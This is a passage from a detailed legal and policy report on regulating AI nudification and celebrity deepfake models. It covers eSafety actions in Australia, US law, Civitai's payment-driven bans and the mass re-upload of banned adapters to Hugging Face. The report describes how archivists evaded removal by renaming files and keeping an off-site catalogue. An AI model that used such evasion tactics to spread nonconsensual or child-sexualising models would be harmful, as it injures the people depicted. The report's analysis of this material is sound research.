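
Hugging Face could not make a comparable argument, since sharing models is its main business. In November 2025 eSafety announced that the company had changed its terms of service after the regulator raised concerns about compliance. Australians had downloaded models from hosts such as Hugging Face and used them to make exploitation material, including depictions of real children and of survivors of abuse. The new terms require all account holders to take steps to minimise the risk that models they upload will produce child exploitation or pro-terror material.

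An Australian rule therefore changed a contract that users accept in every country. If a user in Spain uploads an adapter for making CSAM, Hugging Face can remove it for breach of contract without working out whether the file is illegal in Spain, the United States or Australia. This is useful because few countries have laws about models themselves.

However, the change did not in itself remove any models. The standard obliges Hugging Face to enforce its terms when it learns of a breach, but does not require the company to inspect each model before publication. It also leaves open what counts as "appropriate steps" for a hobbyist, who can choose training pictures carefully but cannot control what other people do with the file. Because the standard protects only users in Australia, a host might in some cases be able to comply by blocking a model only there.

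It is also unclear which uploads the new terms cover. In its Senate briefing, eSafety says in one passage that they apply to all account holders, but in another it refers to users who upload "powerful models". Section 13 does not distinguish between powerful models and others. If the terms did, uploaders of small adapters could argue that they had no obligations.

### A nudification provider that left and returned

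eSafety's other success of November 2025 concerned a British company that ran three nudification websites. eSafety did not name it, to avoid advertising the sites, but the news agency AFP identified it as Itai Tech, which Ofcom had fined a week earlier, according to The Star's *Sites allowing AI-generated child abuse images taken offline in Australia* (2025). The websites had about 100,000 visits a month from Australia and had featured in cases where someone made sexual images of school pupils.

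The regulator had sent the company a warning on 2 September. eSafety's *Formal Warning* (2025) classified the websites as AI generators rather than model hosts, so the stricter duties applied. The regulator found that the company had no effective way to stop users from making child exploitation material and could not automatically detect CSAM in the results. Unlike Ofcom's fine, the warning dealt with the pictures the sites produced. It carried no financial penalty, but the company withdrew the sites from Australia.

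The withdrawal applied only to Australia, so customers elsewhere could still use the sites to make a nude image from a photograph of an Australian child. By May 2026 the sites had a new owner and were open to Australians again, with age checks and other safety measures that eSafety (2026) did not describe. Age checks may stop pupils from using the sites on their classmates, which was one of the main problems in Australia, but they do not stop adults, so protection against adult users depends on the other measures.

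A provider in Argentina was less cooperative at first, ignoring eSafety's letters about a separate code that has required age checks for pornography since March 2026. In May the regulator gave it 14 days to comply and warned that it could seek a penalty or order search engines to remove the site from their results. The provider then closed the site and two related ones to Australians until it had introduced age checks, according to eSafety's *Another three 'nudifying' services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts*. A penalty would have been hard to collect in Argentina, but eSafety could have acted against search engines without Argentina's help.

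In June 2026 eSafety said that the seven most popular nudification services in Australia had all either left or taken measures to comply. This is a better result than Ofcom had with many small foreign sites. eSafety's statement does not show how many customers moved to less popular services or used a downloaded model instead.

### Compliance since 2025 and a new law

There is little public evidence about whether model hosts follow the standard. In early December 2026, eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* listed only one action under it, the warning to the British company, and none against a model host. That does not prove that hosts comply, because the regulator does much of its work through private letters. In January 2026 eSafety had seven investigations open under its codes and standards. It named X and the chatbot Grok as the subjects of two investigations, with the Grok investigation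 under this standard, but neither concerned the hosting of models. Since December 2025 the regulator has been able to demand a yearly report from each host on the models that broke the host's terms, but it does not seem to have published one.

The standard may soon be repealed. In November 2026 the Australian Parliament passed a law that places a general "digital duty of care" on internet companies and replaces the existing online codes, according to The News International's *Australia tightens rules on internet platforms with new harmful content law* (2026). The government's September draft, the Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), proposed repealing both codes and standards. It also proposed higher penalties for large companies, of up to A$109 million, according to Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026).

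Some of the new powers are already in effect. eSafety can order the removal or blocking of a website or app whose main purpose or use is making fake nudes, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*. Unlike the standard, this power is not limited to pictures of children. It is well suited to nudification sites but not to Hugging Face and GitHub, because most of their files have nothing to do with nudity. If the standard's duties for hosts disappear, eSafety would probably have to rely on the general duty of care to deal with a nudification model on either site.

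## The United States: the law where the main hosts sit

Hugging Face changed its terms for eSafety without any order from an American court. If a host refuses to cooperate and has no office or bank account that a foreign regulator can reach, the regulator needs help from the United States, where Hugging Face, Civitai and GitHub have their headquarters. Federal law punishes people who publish sexual deepfakes and requires websites to remove them, but it appears to lack an equivalent of Britain's offences of making or supplying the tools. Hosts also have broad immunity for what their users upload, and uploaders can argue that the Constitution protects a model file as speech.

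### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without that person's consent. It covers real photographs and "digital forgeries", which are software-made or software-altered images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. If a forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended or caused harm and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a child.

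The offence is publishing the picture, so an American who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it to himself does not commit it, although a Briton who did the same would break British law. Someone who uploads an adapter for making such pictures does not commit it either, because the adapter itself is not a picture.

The Act also includes a removal rule for websites, which took effect on 19 May 2026. A platform that receives a valid request must remove the image and any duplicates within 48 hours or face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites to comply* (2026) specifies that the duplicates are "known identical copies". Exact hash matching can find those copies, but the victim may have to send a new request for a cropped version.

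The duty applies to services that "primarily" provide a forum for users' content, as IAPP's *Take It Down Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement* explains. That probably includes a site where people post models with sample pictures. If so, the British actress in the earlier example could make an American host remove nude samples from the adapter's page, since the Act does not require victims to be American. But the host could leave the adapter itself up for visitors to download.

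The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal duty. Before the deadline, it sent reminders to large companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). On the day the duty took effect, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms, then warned twelve nudification sites. In its letter to them, the FTC objected that people had no way to request the removal of images "appearing on the platform". A site could fix that by adding a form and still sell fake nudes. The form would also be of little use to a woman whose picture only the customer has seen.

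In the letters, the FTC did not formally find that any site had broken the law. In September it was still inviting victims to report platforms that missed the deadline (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). It does not appear to have sued anyone under the Act so far.

### Section 230 and uploaded models

Section 230, part of a 1996 law, says that no provider of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If the actress sued the host for continuing to offer the Spaniard's adapter after she complained, the host would answer that the Spaniard made the file and that she was suing it for publishing his work. She would probably lose, because American courts have held since the 1990s that Section 230 protects a website even after a complaint. In Britain and the European Union, by contrast,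 a host that knows about an illegal file must act or lose its safe harbour.

The immunity does not apply to federal criminal law, so federal prosecutors could charge a host that knowingly helped distribute CSAM. It overrides conflicting state laws, including criminal ones. It probably does not cancel the Take It Down Act's removal duty, since Congress passed that duty later and aimed it at these same websites, but a platform sued by the FTC might argue that it does.

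A website also loses the immunity for content that it helped to create. If a host runs a model on its own computers and the model generates a fake nude from a customer's prompt, a victim can argue that the host made at least part of the picture. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that Section 230 might not protect what an AI system generates, but the Court has not decided the question. A host that only stores the model file is much safer.

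### The argument that a model file is speech

Even a law aimed at uploaders, which Section 230 would not block, has to comply with the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. The argument for protecting model files starts from the claim that computer code can be speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program, sued because the government required a licence to publish it online. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled for him in 1999, reasoning that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas to one another.

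The judges stressed that they did not consider all software expressive. Their court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case before a larger panel, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. *Bernstein* is therefore influential but not binding. Another appeals court reached a similar conclusion about encryption code in 2000.

Treating weights like source code is a harder step, because nobody writes weights by hand or can read them like a program. Defenders of open models can answer that a digital song is also a list of unreadable numbers, but a song file reproduces something a musician expressed, whereas weights contain no particular picture until someone enters a prompt. A developer who publishes weights so that researchers can study how the model works has a better claim to be communicating through the file.

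Defenders must also show that a ban would restrict expression rather than the supply of a machine. This is easier for an image model than for most software, because it produces pictures, which are usually speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although neither is speech. A ban on a general base model would similarly take away a tool that people use to express themselves. This argument is much weaker for an adapter that people use almost entirely to make illegal pictures.

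If the First Amendment applies, the outcome depends largely on how strictly a court reviews the law. An uploader would argue that the state objects to the content of the pictures, so the law must be the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. The uploader would add that the state can already punish people who publish the pictures, so it doesn't need to ban the file. The state would reply that it regulates what the file does. It could cite a 2001 decision by a federal appeals court in New York about a program for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted the program's function. The state could also point out that punishing publishers achieves little when they are anonymous or live abroad.

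No appeals court seems to have decided whether model weights are speech. A court would probably protect a general model against a broad ban, but it would have good reason to uphold a narrow law against files built and advertised for making fake nudes. The Spaniard may have no First Amendment rights while he is in Spain, but his American host does and could still raise the free-speech argument in a case against it.

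### Gun files that stayed in circulation

The longest dispute about dangerous files concerns gun designs. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing firearms. In 2013 people downloaded its design for a plastic pistol about 100,000 times within days, before the State Department made the company remove it. Copies continued to circulate on other sites. When the company prepared to publish again in 2018, Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, blocked it. He reasoned that posting the files on the company's own site could still do harm, even if a determined person could find them in some remote part of the internet.

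According to *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), the company took its files down by 31 July 2018 after New Jersey threatened to sue, then mailed them to customers on USB drives until November. That month New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to unlicensed people in the state. The company resumed online publication in 2020, but it now screens visitors and refuses people in New Jersey without a federal licence and everyone outside the United States. New Jersey's law therefore changed how a company in another state behaved, but it did not affect copies that other people already had.

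The company argued that New Jersey was restricting its speech. In February 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey, upheld the dismissal of the case. Judge Krause wrote that the First Amendment covers some code but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The company had not described its files in enough detail for the court to decide which kind they were, and had declined an earlier chance to add facts.

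The judges never decided whether the gun files were speech, so *In groundbreaking decision Third Circuit finds no constitutional barrier to regulating distribution* (2026), by the gun-control group Everytown Law, goes too far in presenting the ruling as confirmation that states may restrict them. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) even concludes that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, depending on how expressive judges find it. Under Krause's approach, someone who sued over a banned model would have to explain what people communicate by sharing or using the weights, because calling them code would not be enough.

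In August 2026, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more", and argued that the appeals courts disagree with one another on this. A ruling could also affect model files.

### Pictures of children who do not exist

The case for banning a model is strongest if all the pictures it is meant to make are illegal. For CSAM this depends on whether the pictures show a real child and whether they are obscene. American courts call a picture obscene if it appeals to a "prurient" interest in sex, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious value. Lee (2026), in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, goes through the Supreme Court's decisions, which lead to these results:

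| What the picture shows | Distribution | Possession at home |
|---|---|---|
| A real child being abused | Crime | Crime |
| An invented child, obscene | Crime | Protected, according to the Seventh Circuit |
| An invented child, not obscene | Protected | Protected |

The last row comes from *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Congress had banned computer-generated images that appeared to show minors in sexual situations, whether or not they were obscene. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because earlier cases had allowed states to forbid CSAM to protect the children used to make it, and these images involved no child. The Court did not rule on innocent photographs of real children altered to look sexual, which it considered closer to ordinary CSAM. A model trained on a particular child's face is therefore in a weaker constitutional position than one that invents faces.

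Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law against obscene images of minors, including minors who do not exist. Prosecutors used it against Steven Anderegg, a software engineer. They allege that he ran Stable Diffusion on his laptop with add-ons that expanded what it could generate, made hundreds of images of children and sent some to a minor on Instagram. Meta, which owns Instagram, reported the messages. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with sending them to a minor.

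The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and in August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, agreed. The appeals court relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), where the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. The government argued that AI images could help abusers groom children, make abuse seem normal, sustain the market for real CSAM and make real victims harder to identify. As Lee explains, the Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in *Ashcroft*, and a lower court had to follow that decision.

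Lee and one colleague were uneasy about this. They wrote in a separate opinion that they would benefit from further guidance, because AI images have become nearly impossible to tell from photographs. The other three charges against Anderegg stand. Another appeals court had already rejected a defence based on *Ashcroft* in *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, but under a part of the 2003 law that covers production, receipt and distribution.

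The Seventh Circuit's reasoning could also protect people who possess models. If a state may not punish a man for having an obscene picture of an invented child at home, it would find it hard to justify punishing him for having the model used to make it. Britain's new offence of possessing such a model would therefore face a serious challenge in an American court. An offence of supplying the model would be more likely to survive, because *Stanley* does not protect distribution.

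### Minnesota's ban and federal opposition to state laws

Minnesota has gone further than Congress with *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, which took effect on 1 August 2026. The law forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, program or other service from letting people "access, download, or use" it to nudify a picture of an identifiable person, which means adding a realistic intimate body part that the original did not show. Victims can sue, and the state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

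The word "download" suggests that the law covers models as well as websites. However, the law exempts tools that require a user's "technical skill", defined as substantial skill and judgement in directing the output. An image program that is hard to use might qualify, but a model that digitally undresses someone after one short instruction would not. It is unclear how a court would treat a base model that can do this only with someone else's adapter, and the European Union's phrase "significant technical modification" raises the same question. The law also leaves Section 230 unchanged, so a host could claim immunity for a model that a user uploaded.

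Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, challenged the law in court five days before it took effect. Masnick (2026) supports the challenge in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, although he condemns nudification apps and Grok's sexualised pictures. He considers the law far too broad. The law's text gives this view some support, since it has no exception for people who consent to a nude picture of themselves.

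Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law in September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on free speech, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during the appeal, MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. The order does not decide whether the law, the country's first ban of this kind, is constitutional.

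A 2025 California law, AB 621, lets victims and public prosecutors sue the operators of deepfake pornography services, as well as companies that knowingly help keep those services running. States and cities can also use general business law, as San Francisco did against several nudification sites.

The federal government has also tried to limit state AI laws in general. A budget bill included a ban on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a proposed federal law that would override many of them. The order said the proposal should spare child-safety laws, so a state ban on tools for making CSAM might survive, while a ban that protects only adults would be at greater risk. The case against Minnesota, however, was brought by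 a company, not the task force.

### What a foreign regulator can expect from an American court

A foreign state gets the most help from the United States when it wants evidence about conduct that is also criminal there, and the least when it wants to collect a fine or have a lawful American company remove a file.

| What the foreign state or victim wants | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The identity of someone who uploaded CSAM | Usually available through treaty channels |
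| Extradition of someone who published a sexual deepfake | Possible, because publication is now a federal crime |
| Extradition of someone who only supplied a nudification adapter | Unlikely without a matching American offence |
| Payment of a regulator's fine | Very unlikely |
| Damages from a host for a user's model | Unlikely because of Section 230 |
| An order that makes a host delete a model | Very unlikely |

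The Take It Down Act affects extradition. The treaty between Britain and the United States generally requires the conduct to be punishable by at least a year in prison in both countries. An American who publishes a fake nude of a British woman can now meet that condition, since the federal maximum is two years. Uploading only the adapter probably does not meet it, even though Britain could imprison the uploader for up to three years if its law covered him.

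Under an agreement in force since 2022, British police can also send orders for data straight to American companies when investigating offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Both of Britain's new tool offences meet that threshold. The agreement lets the United States object if Britain wants to use the data in a prosecution that raises free-speech concerns, so an uploader's *Bernstein* argument could come up even in a British case.

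Fines are much harder to enforce. Most American states have adopted a uniform law on foreign judgments that covers awards of money but excludes fines and penalties, so 4chan did not have to rely on the First Amendment alone when it refused to pay Ofcom. A victim who wins damages from an uploader abroad has a better chance of enforcing the judgment, as long as it is consistent with American free-speech law. If she wins against a host, Section 230 will probably prevent enforcement, as it would probably have blocked her claim in an American court.

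Google's dispute with Equustek, a Canadian manufacturer, shows what could happen to a foreign removal order. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Google to remove the websites of an Equustek rival from its search results worldwide. A federal court in California then blocked enforcement of the order in the United States, because Section 230 protected Google from liability for those websites' content. Canada could still enforce the order within its own borders, where Google had business to lose. A foreign regulator that wants an American host to delete a model is in a similar position. It can act against any business or assets the host has in the regulator's country, or ask the host to apply its own terms of service. Section 230 also protects a host that chooses in good faith to remove objectionable material, so an uploader would have little chance of forcing it to restore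 the model.

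## Civitai: a model host loses its card payments

In May 2025 Civitai, an American website for sharing image models, began removing every model of a real person, for visitors in all countries. Civitai was losing its ability to take card payments, and the companies that might restore it had made the removal a condition. No court or regulator appears to have ordered the removal.

### The supply of celebrity models

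Visitors to Civitai can download models or run them on the site's computers. Running them there requires Buzz, a virtual currency that cost about a dollar per thousand. Until 2025 the site's rules forbade sexual pictures of real people but did not clearly forbid models that could make them. Someone could therefore offer an adapter for generating pictures of an actress as long as the sample pictures on its page were not sexual.

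In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected every model on Civitai that its uploader had labelled "Celebrity", after checking that nearly all of these were meant to produce realistic pictures of identifiable people. Users uploaded 34,439 such models between the site's launch in November 2022 and December 2024, and other users downloaded them 14.9 million times, or about 430 times each on average. Four in five were LoRA adapters. Users added almost 2,400 of the models in the last month of the study.

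Of the hundred most downloaded models, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Most of the women worked in film, television or music, and others were pornography performers or internet personalities. At least one person depicted on the site was not famous, with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers also sorted 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face by hand, using names and descriptions. About 2,000 of these, nearly all on Civitai, were made to depict a real person, and 96 per cent of those depicted women.

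The count depends on uploaders' labels, so it misses unlabelled models and may include some that depict nobody real. It also leaves out models people shared privately. The researchers could not say how often people used the models to make sexual fakes, because download counts don't show how many images people made and the researchers, for ethical reasons, generated none themselves. About one model in seven was labelled "sexy" and very few were labelled "nude", but the site's rules gave uploaders a reason to avoid such words. The study is strong evidence of a large public supply of models of women, with no sign that the women had agreed.

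### From new rules to a ban

Payment processors began pressuring Civitai in January 2025. According to an account Civitai (2025) published that October, they told it to remove all sexual content or lose their services. Civitai refused but offered partial concessions. In April it banned depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis, guns pointed at people and several fetishes. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai also stopped users from earning money with content depicting real people and made that content harder to find.

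This did not satisfy the processor. On 20 May, Civitai announced in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that users would soon be unable to buy Buzz or start a membership by card. It urged them to stock up on Buzz and pay for a year of membership in advance. The processor stopped serving Civitai a day early, on 22 May.

Civitai announced the ban on depicting real people the same day. It covered celebrities and private individuals and applied even to harmless pictures, including fan art of Indiana Jones that looked like Harrison Ford. Uploaders could still save copies of their own files for a short time before Civitai deleted them.

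Tensor.Art, another site for sharing and running image models, temporarily restricted pornographic content and models of celebrities in July, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. It also switched off a feature that let users easily import their models from Civitai. Tensor.Art thought this feature had drawn it into the controversy. In its announcement, it described the changes as temporary and blamed "mandatory requirements from credit card organizations" (404 Media, 2025).

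Later that month, on 24 July, Civitai blocked visitors from Britain.

### What payment firms demanded and what the law required

Civitai gave different reasons for these decisions, and sometimes gave two at once.

| Change in 2025 | What payment firms wanted, by Civitai's account | What the law required at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April: bans on incest, self-harm and some fetishes | Stricter rules before specialist processors would negotiate | Much less, since American law protects most sexual images of invented adults unless they are obscene |
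| May: removal of all models and images of real people | Removal within the week, so that talks could continue | No general removal of models or harmless portraits |
| July: block on British visitors | Nothing | Age checks and risk assessments for a site that served Britain |
| October: free Buzz no longer usable for sexual images | A separation between free currency and sexual content before cards could return | Nothing that Civitai named |

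The May ban is the hardest to classify. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called the removal "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners", but also cited the Take It Down Act, signed that week, and the European Union's AI Act. Neither law required the removal, since the American law covers pictures rather than models and the AI Act's rules on deepfakes then concerned labelling. The laws may still have mattered indirectly, if payment firms saw them as a sign that models of real people were becoming a legal risk.

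This account comes entirely from Civitai, which had good reason to blame someone else for an unpopular decision. Civitai did not name the processor in its notices, and no processor seems to have published its own version.

Civitai blocked British users for a different reason. Its notice, copied into the forum thread *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*, attributed the block entirely to the Online Safety Act. The company objected to biometric age checks, complex risk assessments and personal liability for staff, and thought its team was too small to manage them. The block did little for the actress whose face is in an adapter, because Civitai had banned such models in every country two months earlier.

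That July, a model licence also restricted what Civitai could do, without any government or bank being involved. Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion base models, changed its terms to forbid sexually explicit images. Civitai announced in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it would stop running Stability AI's core models in its image generator.

### How Civitai is paid now

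The cut-off hurt Civitai but did not close it. The number of users who bought Buzz fell from 29,500 in April 2025 to 13,800 in September. In the meantime, the company tried gift cards and cryptocurrency. It wrote that it had spent months approaching every processor that accepts high-risk customers.

Card payments returned in October 2025, but only on a separate site, Civitai Green, which excludes sexual content and takes cards through Stripe. The main site still allowed adult material. In April 2026 Civitai reversed this arrangement by moving adult material to a second site, where customers can pay only in cryptocurrency, according to Sogni's *Civitai alternative*. Sogni, a competitor, has an interest in making Civitai look inconvenient, but its description fits Civitai's own account of what payment processors would accept.

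Civitai's two sites use the same files and download count for a model, but since November 2026 creators have been able to give it a different title, description and cover picture on each site, according to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026). Civitai checks the listing on the general site for mature content. Payment firms therefore seem to have had more effect on how the company presents and sells adult models than on whether it hosts them.

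### Whether the bans have held

Civitai does not appear to have lifted its ban on models of real people. In May 2025 it said it was working on ways to verify consent, which might eventually let some of these models return. The rule has also become normal among its competitors. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) examined eight model-sharing sites and found that all seven with published content policies prohibited or restricted models of real people.

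Enforcement is harder to judge because nobody seems to have repeated the Oxford count since the ban. Wang and colleagues found 935 models across the eight sites advertised for making likenesses of real people, but this figure can't be compared with the earlier 34,439. They searched for words such as "nudify", which would miss an adapter listed only under an actress's name, and counted each version and copy separately.

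Users' complaints suggest that the ban made such adapters harder to find. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) studied 4chan discussions from June to November 2025. One user complained in July that people now had to make private adapters of celebrities, and that he could not find any for two women he named. Guides circulated on the forum led to 156 adapters of 141 famous women. Other collections surely exist, but this one was tiny compared with what an ordinary search on Civitai had offered.

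Medeiros and colleagues also found that mentions of models and related tools rose briefly in July and August, and suggest that some sharing may have moved from Civitai to 4chan. This is plausible, but their data begins on 9 June, after the ban, so they could not compare the forum before and after it. Many models that Civitai removed also remain available elsewhere.

The April rules seemed to leave untouched most of the activity they targeted. Wang and colleagues counted 451 new models on Civitai that month, and 446 in May, whose uploaders advertised a purpose that at least one major host restricts. That definition is broad, and Civitai still allowed much of what it covers. Three-quarters of the models in the whole study were sexual, and more than a third copied protected characters. The steady number therefore doesn't prove that uploaders were ignoring the new rules.

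### Why payments can be a chokepoint

When a customer pays by card, the website's bank collects the money from the customer's bank through a network such as Visa or Mastercard. A processor usually connects the website to this system. The network holds the website's bank responsible for the businesses it brings in, and can penalise the bank if they break the rules. A site that no bank or processor will accept cannot take cards, wherever its servers are.

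The best-known evidence that losing card payments matters comes from junk email. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko and colleagues (2011) traced three months of spam to the shops it advertised, which sold medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. They then made more than a hundred purchases and used the card records to identify the bank that collected each payment. Three banks served the sellers of more than 95 per cent of the advertised goods. A seller could replace a lost web address within minutes, but replacing a bank took far longer and cost more because the seller had to persuade a new one to accept its business.

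In *Priceless*, McCoy and colleagues (2012) studied what happened when companies acted on this weakness. Investigators for brand owners bought counterfeit goods, identified the merchant accounts and complained to the card networks. Banks then closed many of the accounts. Sustained complaints seriously disrupted some sellers. Others looked for new banks or screened their customers more carefully to keep investigators out.

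Civitai was an easier target than the spammers in one respect, because it traded openly under its own name. It also had to pay for storing files and generating images. It spent five months looking for a way to take cards again and found one only for a site without sexual content.

Pressure from card networks is also harder to escape by moving abroad than a government ban. If a government bans a model host, users can move to one in another country, but that host probably wants to take Visa and Mastercard too. Tensor.Art was an obvious alternative for Civitai's users, and within two months it had adopted similar limits and closed the easiest way to transfer models from Civitai. Few governments could have made two competing hosts adopt such limits so quickly. Cryptocurrency reduces the card networks' advantage but does not remove it, since fewer than half as many people were buying Buzz after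 Civitai lost card payments.

### Uploaders who want no money

The comparison with spam has an obvious weakness. Spammers advertised to sell, so they had no reason to continue if nobody could pay them, but many people train adapters as a hobby or for attention. Hawkins and colleagues estimate that all 34,439 celebrity models together had earned about $1,500 in tips, or roughly four cents each. Half of the uploaders had posted only one model. Users on 4chan also had little interest in paying for what they could make themselves. About 90 per cent of reactions there to a shared adapter were positive, while 30 per cent of reactions to links for commercial nudification products were negative.

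Besides tips, creators could earn Buzz through Civitai's bounties. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* found at least one bounty for a model of a private person. Most of the bounties were for LoRA adapters, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026). In November 2026 Civitai added a service for hiring creators directly, which holds the customer's Buzz until the customer accepts the work.

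Some creators also sell outside the site. Wang and colleagues linked 668 models, mostly of pornography and fictional characters, through shared accounts and documents that advertised a commission service. One document displayed 914 completed orders. But fewer than a quarter of the models in their study had any outside link, and many of those links led only to social media or a chat group. Payment firms can reach professional sellers, but these sellers are probably a minority of uploaders.

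Payment pressure affects hobbyist model makers through the host. They lose the catalogue where strangers find their models and the computers that run those models for people who can't run them themselves. The pressure cannot stop anyone willing to give a file away, and it doesn't work on a host that can operate without card income.

### The dispute over payment firms as regulators

Civitai complained in October 2025 that creativity was being "held hostage by risk assessment departments". The company has a financial interest, but the complaint is serious. Civitai's users lost lawful material because of a decision by a firm they could not identify. Nobody published the decision or gave them a way to appeal. The First Amendment would have limited a legislature, but it does not bind a private company. And since a few networks handle most card payments, a business they turn away can't simply switch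 to a rival.

Other lawful work has suffered in the same way. In July 2025 the online game shop Steam removed some adult games, and its smaller competitor itch.io hid all its adult listings from search, after an Australian campaign group complained to payment companies about games depicting rape and incest. Mastercard said it had not required any restrictions and allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that payment processors had cited Mastercard's rule against sales that could damage its brand. Game makers could not tell which company had made the decision.

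Defenders of payment firms reply that no business has to help sell a product it considers dangerous, and that these firms carry some of the legal and financial risk if the product is illegal. They add that the firms did not ban anything outright, since Civitai still offers adult models to people who pay in cryptocurrency. Their main argument is that payment firms can protect people whom the law has so far neglected. Under American law in May 2025, a woman who found an adapter that reproduced her face had little chance of making a host delete it. The payment firms' condition led Civitai to delete adapters of thousands of people within weeks.

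The reply is convincing for models of real people, who never agreed to appear in them, but much weaker for pictures of invented adults. Mastercard already makes a similar distinction for ordinary pornography. Since 2021 it has required the banks of adult sites to confirm that the sites document the age and consent of everyone shown. A similar published rule for models would give hosts a clear standard to follow, and it would not have covered most of what Civitai banned in April. It would still have required removing the Harrison Ford fan art, unless it exempted harmless pictures.

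Governments can also use payment firms to get around legal limits on their power. In 2015 Thomas Dart, a sheriff in Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard urging them to stop serving Backpage, a classified-advertising site with an adult services section, and both soon did. The Seventh Circuit ordered him to stop pressuring the card companies, because he was using veiled threats to suppress speech he had no authority to ban. Ofcom has to persuade a court before it can cut off a site's British income, but processors could drop Civitai without going to court.

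## Hugging Face: removals, re-uploads and an outside audit

In May 2025, Civitai deleted its models of real people after giving uploaders time to save their own. Some users saved other people's models too, and by July they had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, a general host that universities and large companies use. Anyone who knew where to look could download them there.

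### Five thousand models without names

The copying began on Discord, a chat service, earlier in May, when Civitai first indicated that its rules would change. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that the copying sped up once Civitai announced the ban. In July the Discord group still had hundreds of members, who were looking for deleted models and uploading them to Hugging Face. Some used software that handled many files at once.

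The uploaders gave the files titles such as "LORA" or "Test model", so a visitor to Hugging Face could not find an adapter by searching for an actress's name, or tell from its page whom it depicted. The archivists listed the models on a separate website, with their old names and sample pictures. Civitai had provided both the storage and the catalogue, whereas Hugging Face provided only the storage, probably without knowing what most of the files were, and had no control over the people who ran the catalogue.

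This makes it harder for victims to complain, and in Britain and the European Union a host's duty to act usually starts with a complaint. If the British actress in the earlier example searched Hugging Face for her name, she would find nothing to report.

404 Media's reporter found the copies with the help of Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, who had a spreadsheet listing the name, old address and hash of each model Civitai had deleted. Judging by the spreadsheet, Civitai had removed at least 50,000 models of real people, and roughly a tenth of those were copied to Hugging Face. Users may have kept many others privately.

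Archivists have a reason to leave their files unaltered, so Hugging Face could probably have found many of the copies, whatever their titles, by comparing its files with Civitai's hashes. There is no sign that the two companies tried this. Hugging Face would still have had to decide what to do with the matches, because Civitai's ban also covered harmless uses. The great majority of the copied models depicted female celebrities, but two depicted Vladimir Putin, whom people might want to mock.

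### What the company removed and what it left

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. A week later, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported a more serious case. One model on the site was explicitly for making sexual pictures of an actress and made her look like a teenager. The journalists' reverse image search of its sample pictures returned photographs of her as a child. The model had been online for almost five months, since well before Civitai's ban. A second model made videos of the same actress, and its description referred to a film that came out when she was 15.

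Dozens of other models had file names that openly described pornography of female celebrities. A few accounts had uploaded much of this material, and one user's profile mentioned the archiving project.

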